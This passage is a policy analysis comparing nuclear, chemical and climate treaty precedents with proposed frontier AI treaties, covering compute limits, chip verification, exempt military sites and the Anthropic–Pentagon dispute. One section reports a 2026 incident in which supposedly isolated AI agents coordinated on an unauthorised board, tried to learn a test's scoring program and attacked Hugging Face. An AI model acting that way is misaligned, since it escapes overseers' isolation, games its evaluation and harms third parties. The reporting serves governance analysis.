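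The Chemical Weapons Convention had to apply to armed forces because they held the stockpiles. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) worked inside military depots and watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023. This is good evidence that military sites can sometimes be inspected despite secrecy, though the governments had already decided to give up the weapons there.

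### Challenge inspections and managed access

A state could also hide a stockpile at an undeclared site. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any party request a *challenge inspection* of any location in another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

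Suppose one party suspects that a neighbour is filling shells with nerve agent at a missile base. The neighbour may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border or airport. It then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the base's perimeter. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove evidence.

Inside the base, the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see, a procedure called *managed access*. The base commander can remove secret papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. The commander can also limit chemical analysis to a test for whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The inspectors would then learn whether a storeroom contained traces of sarin without learning anything about the propellant in missiles kept there.

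If a base has 40 similar bunkers, the commander can ask the inspectors to choose a few at random to inspect. He doesn't know in advance which ones they will pick, so he cannot safely hide shells in any of them. In exceptional cases, only one inspector may enter a particular room.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that limits inspectors' access, a practice called managed access, must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withholds is unrelated to the suspected breach. It cannot use managed access to conceal a breach. On paper, these rules answer the argument that inspection necessarily reveals military secrets. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the procedure would work between hostile governments.

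### Military emissions under Kyoto and Paris

Campaigners often say that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol exempted the military. The actual exemption was narrower. A decision that governments adopted at the Kyoto conference, 2/CP.3, kept two categories out of national totals and told states to report them separately:

- emissions from fuel sold to ships and aircraft engaged in international transport, whether civilian or military
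- emissions from multilateral operations under the Charter of the United Nations

The same decision provides that other emissions from such operations count towards the totals of one or more of the countries involved. Emissions from tank exercises at home, barracks heating and domestic training flights were all supposed to be included in the national total. The international transport category still mattered greatly to a country with forces around the world. The United States, for example, has reported large amounts of military ship and aircraft fuel as international.

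During the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, the Pentagon pressed for protection of its overseas operations. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, told the Senate in 1998 that the negotiators had obtained everything the military had asked for. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it may do the same with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Its parties report their emissions under common rules and use guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which have a category for military fuel. A country should count the fuel its army burns at home, although people often describe military reporting under Paris as voluntary. It can largely avoid giving a separate military figure by marking the number as confidential or merging it with another category. Outsiders then can't tell whether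 the total is complete.

Parkinson and Cottrell (2022), in *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, estimate that militaries produce about 5.5% of the world's emissions, with a range of roughly 3% to 7%. They had to extrapolate from the few countries that publish usable data. Their figure also includes the supply chain, such as the steel and electricity that arms manufacturers use, which national inventories normally count under industry. The share missing from national totals is therefore probably well below 5.5%, but poor reporting makes it hard to say how far below.

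### Who decides, what outsiders see, and whether states have cheated

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Climate agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a military use is allowed? | The state, unless the use is a nuclear explosive | The treaty, through its permitted purposes | No limit on any particular use |
| Who can question the state's claim? | The IAEA, on procedures and reporting | Any party, by requesting an inspection | Expert reviewers, from the state's own report |
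| What can outsiders see? | The amount and composition of withdrawn material | Any site, with unrelated secrets covered | The figures that the state publishes |

No arrangement under paragraph 14 exists, so none has been abused. The nearest case is Iran, which says it needs its enriched uranium, including some enriched to 60%, for ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station but no other nuclear sites.

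Iran's claim does not release the uranium from safeguards, because Iran and the Agency would first have to make an arrangement. But the claim shows how a government could use the provision politically. Several respected countries will soon have submarine fuel outside ordinary inspection, and Iran can cite them to demand the same treatment. It would be hard to explain on purely technical grounds why Australia may use weapon-grade fuel and Iran may not.

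It is also difficult to base trust on a country's record. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA criticised South Korea for enriching uranium and separating plutonium without reporting it. But according to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Agency has concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A government that had already made up its mind about South Korea could treat either fact as decisive.

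States have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention more openly. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns. None of the convention's permitted purposes covers such attacks, so they were violations rather than misuses of an exemption. But chlorine's many civilian uses made it easier to obtain.

The exemption for law enforcement has caused more argument. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe the operation as policing, and critics feared that armies would use the same excuse to develop incapacitating weapons. In 2021 the convention's parties decided by vote that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. The parties thus narrowed the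 exemption after experience showed its dangers, but this took 19 years.

Under the climate agreements, abuse is harder to identify because the rules let governments disclose so little about their armed forces. A government that includes its air force's fuel in a general transport category may be following the guidelines, but its report could look the same as one that breaks them by omitting the fuel entirely. Expert reviews under the agreements must respect national sovereignty and avoid intrusion, so they will not include airbase inspections.

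### Where the analogy with AI fails

Paragraph 14 relies on the fact that a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place. If a state moves fuel into a submarine, its civilian stock falls by that amount, and inspectors can compare the two figures. AI model weights can be copied, so a company that supplies them to a defence ministry still has the original, and its inventory shows no loss. The same is true if a thief copies the weights.

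When a navy returns its spent fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure it and apply safeguards again. Returning an AI model means little, because a ministry that hands one back after a cyber operation may have kept copies. It could also have retrained one of them to remove its protections against misuse, and inspecting the returned copy would not reveal this.

The general purpose criterion would suit AI better in one respect, because it could cover new kinds of AI without constant amendment. Governments could prohibit anyone, including an army, from developing or using a model for the purpose of making biological weapons. The rule would not have to distinguish civilian from military AI, and it would build on a prohibition that most governments have already accepted in the Biological Weapons Convention.

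Compliance would be much harder to check for AI than for chemical weapons. A tonne of nerve agent is plainly more than a laboratory needs, but a computing centre with 100,000 advanced chips is a reasonable size for training either a commercial chatbot or a model for a military cyber unit. The operator can switch from one to the other overnight without altering the building. Chemical samples can also show what a plant produced weeks earlier, whereas a chip keeps little trace of a finished calculation unless someone has designed a way to record it.

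Managed access has a similar weakness. The commander at the missile base can cover almost everything because the inspectors only need to know whether any of a short list of substances is present. There is no comparable list of forbidden calculations. An inspector judging whether a model was dangerous might need to run it, which could reveal the abilities the government wanted to hide. Chips are easier to count than copies of a model, so several proposals for frontier AI treaties concentrate on computing centres.

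A test of purpose also doesn't cover accidents. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon only if someone intends to use it as one, but nobody intends to lose control of an AI model. A ministry that trained a model for logistics could satisfy any list of permitted purposes and still lose control of it. A rule on this danger would therefore have to cover how developers test and secure models, whatever the models are for.

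Climate agreements can work despite a partial exemption for military emissions because warming depends on total emissions. If military fuel accounts for a few per cent of the total and nobody limits it, cuts elsewhere still reduce warming. The risk from frontier AI may be more concentrated, since a single badly secured military model could cause very large harm even if every civilian developer followed strict rules.

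The NPT's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states is another poor precedent for AI. Its safeguards apply mainly to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, most of which had none to give up. The United States and China hold most of the computing power for advanced AI and have renounced very little. If an AI treaty treated them as the NPT treats nuclear-weapon states, inspectors would mainly visit countries that could not train a frontier model.

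## Proposed frontier AI treaties and the problem of exempt military sites

Researchers who draft treaties on frontier AI mostly want to limit the computation used to train a model. They measure it in floating point operations, as the EU does when it decides which models count as general-purpose. Such a limit applies whatever the model is for, so it can bind both a company and a defence ministry without anyone having to decide whether a model is civilian or military. The difficulty arises when another government wants to check the ministry's computers.

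No government backs these draft treaties, and they did not come out of a negotiation. No mandate or statute required them to exclude defence, and the two main proposals of 2025 both include it.

### A training limit that binds armed forces

The more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. Article IV of their draft sets three limits:

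- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans a run of more than 10^22 operations must report it and get approval.

The draft treaty's highest compute limit is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier when the draft was written. Each party promises to respect the limits and to enforce them on everyone in its jurisdiction, including its army, its intelligence agencies and their contractors. The draft has no defence exclusion or national security exemption, and its ban on research into better training methods also applies to governments.

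These duties would be extraordinary for a military project. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and give written approval before a training run of more than 10^22 operations can start. The coalition's technical staff must also have supervised access to the training code and data, which, according to the commentary, will probably include some classified material. If the Pentagon wanted to train a medium-sized model on intelligence reports, a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. Neither government seems at all likely to agree to this today, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

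Article VII(5) makes some allowance for secrecy by letting the technical body use different checks at different computing centres, depending partly on their importance to national security. A sensitive centre might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. The commentary says that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but that somebody must still verify that their centres are not doing dangerous work. The provision therefore changes how inspectors check a military site but not the limits that apply there, and it doesn't clearly relax the approval procedure for training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that lighter checks for some sites could hurt the agreement if other parties thought them unfair.

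The technical body may also authorise carve-outs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these can allow runs above 10^24. The wording does not rule out a military project, but the United States and China could each veto it.

### Who can refuse an inspection

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. This veto may protect a secret base better than Article VII(5) does. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its own council objects.

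The same problem weakens an otherwise quite strict rule, which requires an operator to switch off a centre's chips if the technical body cannot verify what they are doing. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including those about chips used by its own air force.

The other government could take a veto as a sign of cheating and leave the agreement. Article XII also allows a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The Council reviews these actions afterwards. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an army that secretly trained a large logistics model would fall under this article.

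Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. It might, but this looks like the most dangerous part of the plan. Rivals would have the least evidence about military sites, and a government could bomb a nuclear-armed state's computing centre after misreading what was inside.

### The conditional treaty and a civilian alternative

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, in which developers could keep building larger models if each model above a threshold passed audits during its development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and several other countries, would assess each model for risks of loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Separate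 audits would cover the developer's security and risk management.

The treaty "would ideally apply" to public and private sector models, whether for civilian or military use. The word "ideally" leaves open what should happen if governments refuse to include their armed forces. The proposal is an outline, without draft articles or a special procedure for classified projects. It leaves the threshold to the safety institutes, but it rejects the exemption that several earlier proposals gave to an international research laboratory.

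The literature that Scholefield and colleagues review suggests how a military audit might work. Public auditors with security clearances would handle the most sensitive tests. Each institute might be able to run these tests only on models from its own country, and the institutes would recognise each other's results. An American institute could examine a Pentagon model without showing it to foreigners, but China would have to trust the institute's result. That seems adequate between allies but weak between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues do suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion.

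*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, proposes a system limited to civilian AI. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would give governments a reason to join, but they would not constrain a model that a defence ministry builds for itself and never sells.

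| | Superintelligence draft | Conditional treaty | Civilian certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research into better methods | Development without satisfactory audits | Development that breaks international standards |
| Threshold | 10^24 operations, with approval needed from 10^22 | Left to AI safety institutes | 10^24 operations |
| Military models | Covered | "Ideally" covered | Outside the proposal |
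| Special treatment for secret sites | Lighter or more automated checks | None specified | Not needed |

Other proposals set their thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest figure comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Domestic rules have set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, and a 2023 American executive order required reports from 10^26.

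### Counting and finding the chips

Verification starts with chips because they are physical and expensive, and few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and use sales records to trace those already sold.

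The draft would require parties to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each party would have to move these clusters into declared centres and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, then update it every 90 days. Parties would start with the largest centres and have two years to track down the smallest clusters.

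A military could try to leave a site off the register. Scher and colleagues think that even classified programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels. Smuggling weakens this assumption, since they estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already reached China illegally. Inspectors could also use satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy, because it needs its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. It is unclear how easily inspectors could find one with 1,000 chips, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers especially important for military facilities, which foreign intelligence services may be unable to penetrate.

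All of this helps against secret sites. An exempt site poses a different problem, because its location may be public knowledge but nobody is allowed to ask what it does. It could also undermine the register, because a government could take 5,000 chips out of inspection by transferring them there.

### Confirming what a chip has been used for

Satellites and spies can reveal roughly how much computing power a country has, but seldom what it computes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that the inspected state has to cooperate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study, describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one side is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets.

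Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits AI training regardless of purpose would have a different task from the IAEA's. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that nuclear safeguards exist to stop diversion to military purposes. The AI treaty would let an army use AI, so inspectors would need to know only how much training had taken place. A government might find that easier to reveal than what the model was for.

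One way to check whether a data centre is training large models is to restrict its equipment. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors confirm that a centre has only slow connections, they can be fairly sure, without looking at any data, that it is not training a large model. This would stop working if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, so that their conclusions hold even if the technology develops unfavourably.

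The alternative is to check a record of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the available tools into those on the chip, those elsewhere in the computing centre and those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Several of the tools could work together like this:

1. The operator declares what each group of chips did and keeps the code and data.
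2. Taps on the network cables record what passed between the chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical quantities, such as power use, give an independent estimate of how much computing took place.
4. Inspectors choose small parts of the declared work at random, and a trusted computer runs them again.

If repeating the computation gives the recorded results and the sensors show no unexplained activity, the declaration is probably true. An operator who declared a training run as weather forecasting would have to supply a forecasting program that produced the same numbers.

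The last step is the sensitive one, because whoever repeats the work needs all or part of the model. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which computing centres would install simple hardware built only for verification, and the governments would create a separate data centre whose equipment they had all checked. That centre could process a ministry's encrypted records and release only a finding on whether the work had stayed within the rules. The inspectors would never hold the weights, which deals with the main objection to managed access for AI.

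Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a future treaty may have to govern even those uses in detail. On these assumptions, they find that governments could not verify rules on computing in data centres in 2025, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then, so a defence ministry's computing centre is a better candidate for inspection than the software in its drones. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then visit an army's chips without passing a missile store.

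Scher and colleagues warn that the security features of current chips are probably too weak to rely on for remote monitoring. Until such hardware exists, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be off. They mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for inspection from outside. It allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant, and sometimes x-ray them, without going in. The equivalent for a computing centre would be to measure its power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter, which would provide clues but no proof.

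A limit on training also doesn't cover the use of existing models. A ministry could use thousands of copies of a model to develop better training methods, which the draft forbids as research. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement may be out of date, given the UN scientific panel's finding that developers now use AI for most of their new code. Inspectors would need to know what the ministry had asked its models to do to detect such research, and a military has far more reason to hide that than the size of a training run.

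### A hypothetical defence site with 20,000 chips

Suppose a treaty exempts one defence site from inspection. This example is hypothetical. The site has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the site gets 40% of this speed:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

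Dividing a treaty's limit by this figure gives the time the site needs to reach it. For a limit of 10^24 operations, the answer is 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours. For a limit of 10^26 it is a hundred times longer, about 145 days. If the number of chips falls by a factor of ten, the time rises by the same factor:

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 year | 99 years |
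| 200 | 145 days | 40 years |
| 2,000 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the hardware, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast and shortens all the times in the table proportionally.

A small exempt site matters more when the limit is low, because fewer chips are enough to exceed it. A military would need about 7,900 chips to reach 10^26 operations within a year. At 700 watts each, the figure that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, they would draw about 5.5 megawatts before cooling. Reaching 10^24 operations within a year takes about 80 chips and 56 kilowatts, which an ordinary building on a base could supply, so satellites would be little help in finding the site.

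The lower limit would also give the military a larger lead over everyone else. In a year of continuous training, the 20,000-chip site could put about 2.5 × 10^26 operations into one model, which is 2.5 times the higher limit but 250 times the lower one. If all other developers complied with the lower limit, the exempt site could have by far the most capable new model in the world.

Even under a low limit, the danger from an exempt military site comes from going far beyond the limit or from using better methods. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. An army that slightly exceeded the limit with the same methods would gain little it could not already get. Historically, the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If research stopped everywhere except in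 an exempt laboratory, and the laboratory somehow kept up that pace alone, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations there would match a run elsewhere with about 27 times as many operations.

Governments could try to make an exemption safer by capping the number of chips at the site. Inspectors would count the chips without asking about their use, much as the IAEA would account for submarine fuel. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a military with 2,000 chips would need four years to reach it, and those chips may be enough for a good deal of intelligence analysis with existing models. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same margin would allow only 20 chips, barely more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

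The cap would have to apply to all of a country's exempt sites together. If training across several locations becomes as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume, ten exempt sites with 2,000 chips each could reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days, as quickly as the single large site. Inspectors would also have to recount the chips regularly and adjust the cap as newer chips became faster, so they would still need some access to every exempt site.

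## Whether frontier risks can be negotiated without defence

Governments have limited their talks on AI in several ways, and some of these limits leave much more room for frontier risk than others.

| Case | Where the limit comes from | Wording | Who decides whether it applies | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, defence | The organisation's 1949 Statute | "Matters relating to national defence" | Each government, in practice | Covered, apart from defence work |
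| Council of Europe convention, national security | The negotiators | A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" | Each government, in practice | Covered for other uses |
| EU AI Act | The EU's legislators | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The EU's Court of Justice | Covered if sold commercially; otherwise unclear or excluded |
| UN scientific panel and Dialogue | A 2025 General Assembly resolution | "limited to the non-military domain" | UN member states | Open to discussion, except for military use |
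| UN talks on military AI | A 2024 General Assembly resolution | "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" | UN member states | Open to discussion once an army buys or builds one |
| Frontier AI summits | The host's agenda | None | The host | The main subject at first, with companies in mind |
| US–China dialogue | No formal limit | None | The two governments | Testing before release |

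Only the EU has a court that can overrule a government for applying the exclusion too broadly. The General Assembly could lift its limits much more easily than the Council of Europe could change its Statute. For frontier risk, the most important factor is how clearly a limit depends on purpose. Under the EU's exclusion and the convention's national security exemption, a commercial model stays covered when an army also buys it. The mandate of the UN panel and Dialogue also mentions military purposes, but it refers to an undefined "non-military domain" as well, so it is less clear whether such a model would be covered.

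The argument that talks limited to civilian AI must fail rests on four claims: the most dangerous uses of AI are military, governments can move projects under an exemption, compliance cannot be verified if some sites are exempt, and no government will restrain its companies while a rival's armed forces remain unrestricted. Different people hold these claims, and each has a reply.

### Whether the most dangerous uses are military

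*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, compares the dangers of advanced military AI to the existential dangers that nuclear arms control addresses, and argues that traditional arms control is not prepared for military AI. The comparison is plausible for some uses. A model that helps run a missile warning system can do far more harm than one that answers customers' emails, and the warning system's users may have only minutes to question the model's advice.

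The main reply is that the best-known serious incidents of 2026 began in companies' own training and tests. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, on 11–13 July during a test of the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published the same month by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

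A civilian forum could discuss everything that went wrong in the breach, including the failed isolation and the week that passed before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the breach, one participant in the Brookings discussion was more alarmed by how little outsiders can see of developers' internal risk management.

But public incidents are a biased sample. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it within days, whereas a defence ministry that lost control of an agent on its own network would have good reasons to keep it secret. So although the incidents are strong evidence that companies' laboratories are dangerous enough to negotiate about, they provide almost no evidence that military laboratories are safer.

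*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes a position that fits this evidence fairly well. It accepts that military uses are an important part of AI safety governance but examines only non-military settings, where it still finds major risks to assess. The position paper on arms control concedes that it expects military systems to have the same weaknesses as any other AI system, which helps the civilian side. If so, a method for detecting deception in a commercial model should also work on a military one, if the ministry chooses to use it.

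### Moving work under an exemption

Babická and Giacomin call the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption" and stress that it applies to any type of entity. A government that disliked a rule on training could classify a project as national security work and pay the company already running it to continue.

Outsiders might never learn whether a government has rules for AI in defence and national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions across its sample and notes that governments often regulate AI in these two fields through unpublished instruments. It left both fields out of its count because a researcher cannot distinguish an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. Other governments have the same problem, except where their intelligence services can help.

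One argument for negotiating without defence is that commercial models remain covered wherever the military exclusion depends on purpose. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report takes this view of dual-use systems, and Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, quoted by Besliu, notes that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the EU AI Act. Article 2 of the Act excludes military use "with or without modification", so an army may alter a commercial product as it likes, but the developer keeps the same duties for the version it sells to everyone else.

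A developer therefore can't put its main product under the exemption and keep selling it to the public. That would be a serious loss for a company that depends on commercial customers. The reply is much weaker for a ministry that has public funding and doesn't need customers. It is also less certain to help the UN's civilian bodies, whose mandate refers both to military purposes and to an undefined domain.

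Timing is another weakness. If a developer trained its next model under a defence contract and began selling it a year later, European rules would come too late to prevent an escape during training.

### Exempt sites and verification

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, concede that lighter checks at some sites could damage an agreement if other parties thought the arrangement unfair. An exempt site with 20,000 chips could exceed a low training limit in less than two days, which supports their worry. Such a limit cannot work if one party has a large site that nobody may inspect.

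The reply is that rules on chips and model development can apply before anyone chooses a use for the model. Scher and colleagues and the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues both support this view, but their proposals assume that inspectors can get some form of access to military computers. A forum with a civilian mandate would have to work through companies instead.

An agreement that exempts defence could still achieve a good deal by placing duties on private companies. For example, it could require chip makers to record every sale of advanced processors, including sales to armed forces. A government might object that its purchases are a defence matter, but the duty would fall on the seller. Other governments would then know roughly how many chips an exempt site had, and so how fast it could train a model, but not what it used them for.

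This approach works only if the rule depends on something outsiders can count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for computing power, because the frontier moves as developers give models new tools and permissions. That definition is sensible for research, but a treaty that used it would require somebody to test the model itself, and an exempt site could refuse the test.

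Verification also matters less for some rules than for others. If 20 companies agree to secure their model weights properly, thieves have 20 fewer easy targets, whether or not a defence ministry does the same. Verification matters more for a limit on training, because each party accepts it largely on condition that the others do too.

### Rivals' armed forces

The hardest claim to answer is that no government will restrain its companies while a rival's military is unrestrained. Kyle Chan of Brookings comes close to making it when he calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury likewise note in Just Security that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

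Armed forces now buy frontier models from companies, so an agreement that limits those companies also limits what armed forces can buy, even if it exempts the forces themselves. A defence exclusion may therefore reassure governments less than its supporters expect.

However, the claim is false as a general statement. The EU has restrained its companies through the AI Act without waiting for limits on any country's armed forces. Tanner and colleagues mention California's law SB 53, which provides for public reporting on four categories of risk, and report that categories from the international AI safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese law. These rules mostly require tests, safeguards and reports, and do not stop a company from building a more capable model. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

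The argument for negotiating frontier risks without defence is that states share an interest in avoiding accidents and keeping weapons from terrorists. Ministers at the Seoul summit relied on this interest when they warned about non-state actors, although China did not join them. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Their examples were responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reporting systemic risks in finance. Both are civilian subjects, and cooperation on them would place few limits on armed forces.

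The disagreement over excluding defence is mostly about how much military advantage a rule would require governments to give up. Governments can probably agree on incident reports and on safeguards against biological misuse while exempting their armed forces. A limit on training AI models would directly threaten military advantage, so critics seem to be right that it can't be negotiated without including defence.

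### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the company refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the department wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with the company, which raised fears that Anthropic would also lose customers outside defence.

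SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. A dispute about military use threatened to end access to the model for civilian officials who had no part in the dispute.

The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject the company's challenge to a separate designation under a different law. The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).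 The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depended on what the company did, not why. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The dispute is good evidence that civilian and military uses of the same model are hard to separate. A developer's training choices affect every customer, so a safeguard required by a civilian agreement could also apply to the army's use. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the department might also treat such a safeguard as a supply risk, because the judges did not consider the company's motive decisive.

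It is also evidence of how easily an army can change suppliers. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to Anthropic's competitors, and that military bodies and their contractors had until 29 September to remove the company's software. Tanner and colleagues add that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. One company's restrictions do little to constrain a buyer with several alternatives. A rule that bound all frontier developers would be much harder to avoid, unless it exempted versions made for defence.

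The Pentagon did not want contractors to dictate how the military could use their products, and there is a democratic case for leaving such decisions to elected governments. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, condemns the retaliation but also objects to private companies having the final say. It blames Congress for leaving privacy to "the whims of private companies" instead of passing laws. A civilian treaty that excludes defence would also leave unsettled who decides how the military can use AI.

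The dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weaker evidence about the gravest risks. An army that rejects limits on those may still accept a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen.

### A terrorist's biological weapon

Suppose a small group with little scientific training wants to make a pathogen and asks a commercial model for help. Almost all the safeguards that could stop the group are civilian. Governments could agree that developers must test models for this danger before release, build in refusals of such requests, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model weights. They could also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers.

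The argument that civilian talks must fail is weak when the danger is a non-military group using an AI model to cause an epidemic. If a developer moves a model under a military exemption, the group can no longer buy access to it. The United States and China also share an interest in preventing an epidemic, since it could reach both countries.

A civilian mandate could not require a defence ministry to protect its own copy of the model. If the ministry had removed the model's refusals for its biodefence staff, a thief or a disloyal employee could pass on a more dangerous version than the commercial one. The mandate also could not cover a state that helped the group through its own weapons programme, although the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids that.

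Secrecy may be a bigger problem in practice. Tanner and colleagues report that the US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". If a government also classifies what it learns about biological risks, that evidence would fall outside the mandate. Other governments may then not hear that a commercial model on sale in their countries is dangerous, even though the mandate covers the model.

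An open-weight release by a developer in a country outside the agreement would also defeat many of these measures. That gap is serious, but it comes from incomplete membership, so covering the armed forces of member states would not close it.

### Loss of control of a model in training

A civilian forum could set rules for how companies isolate a model in training, what they test for and when they must report an escape. These rules would cover most of the known danger, because companies train nearly all the leading models.

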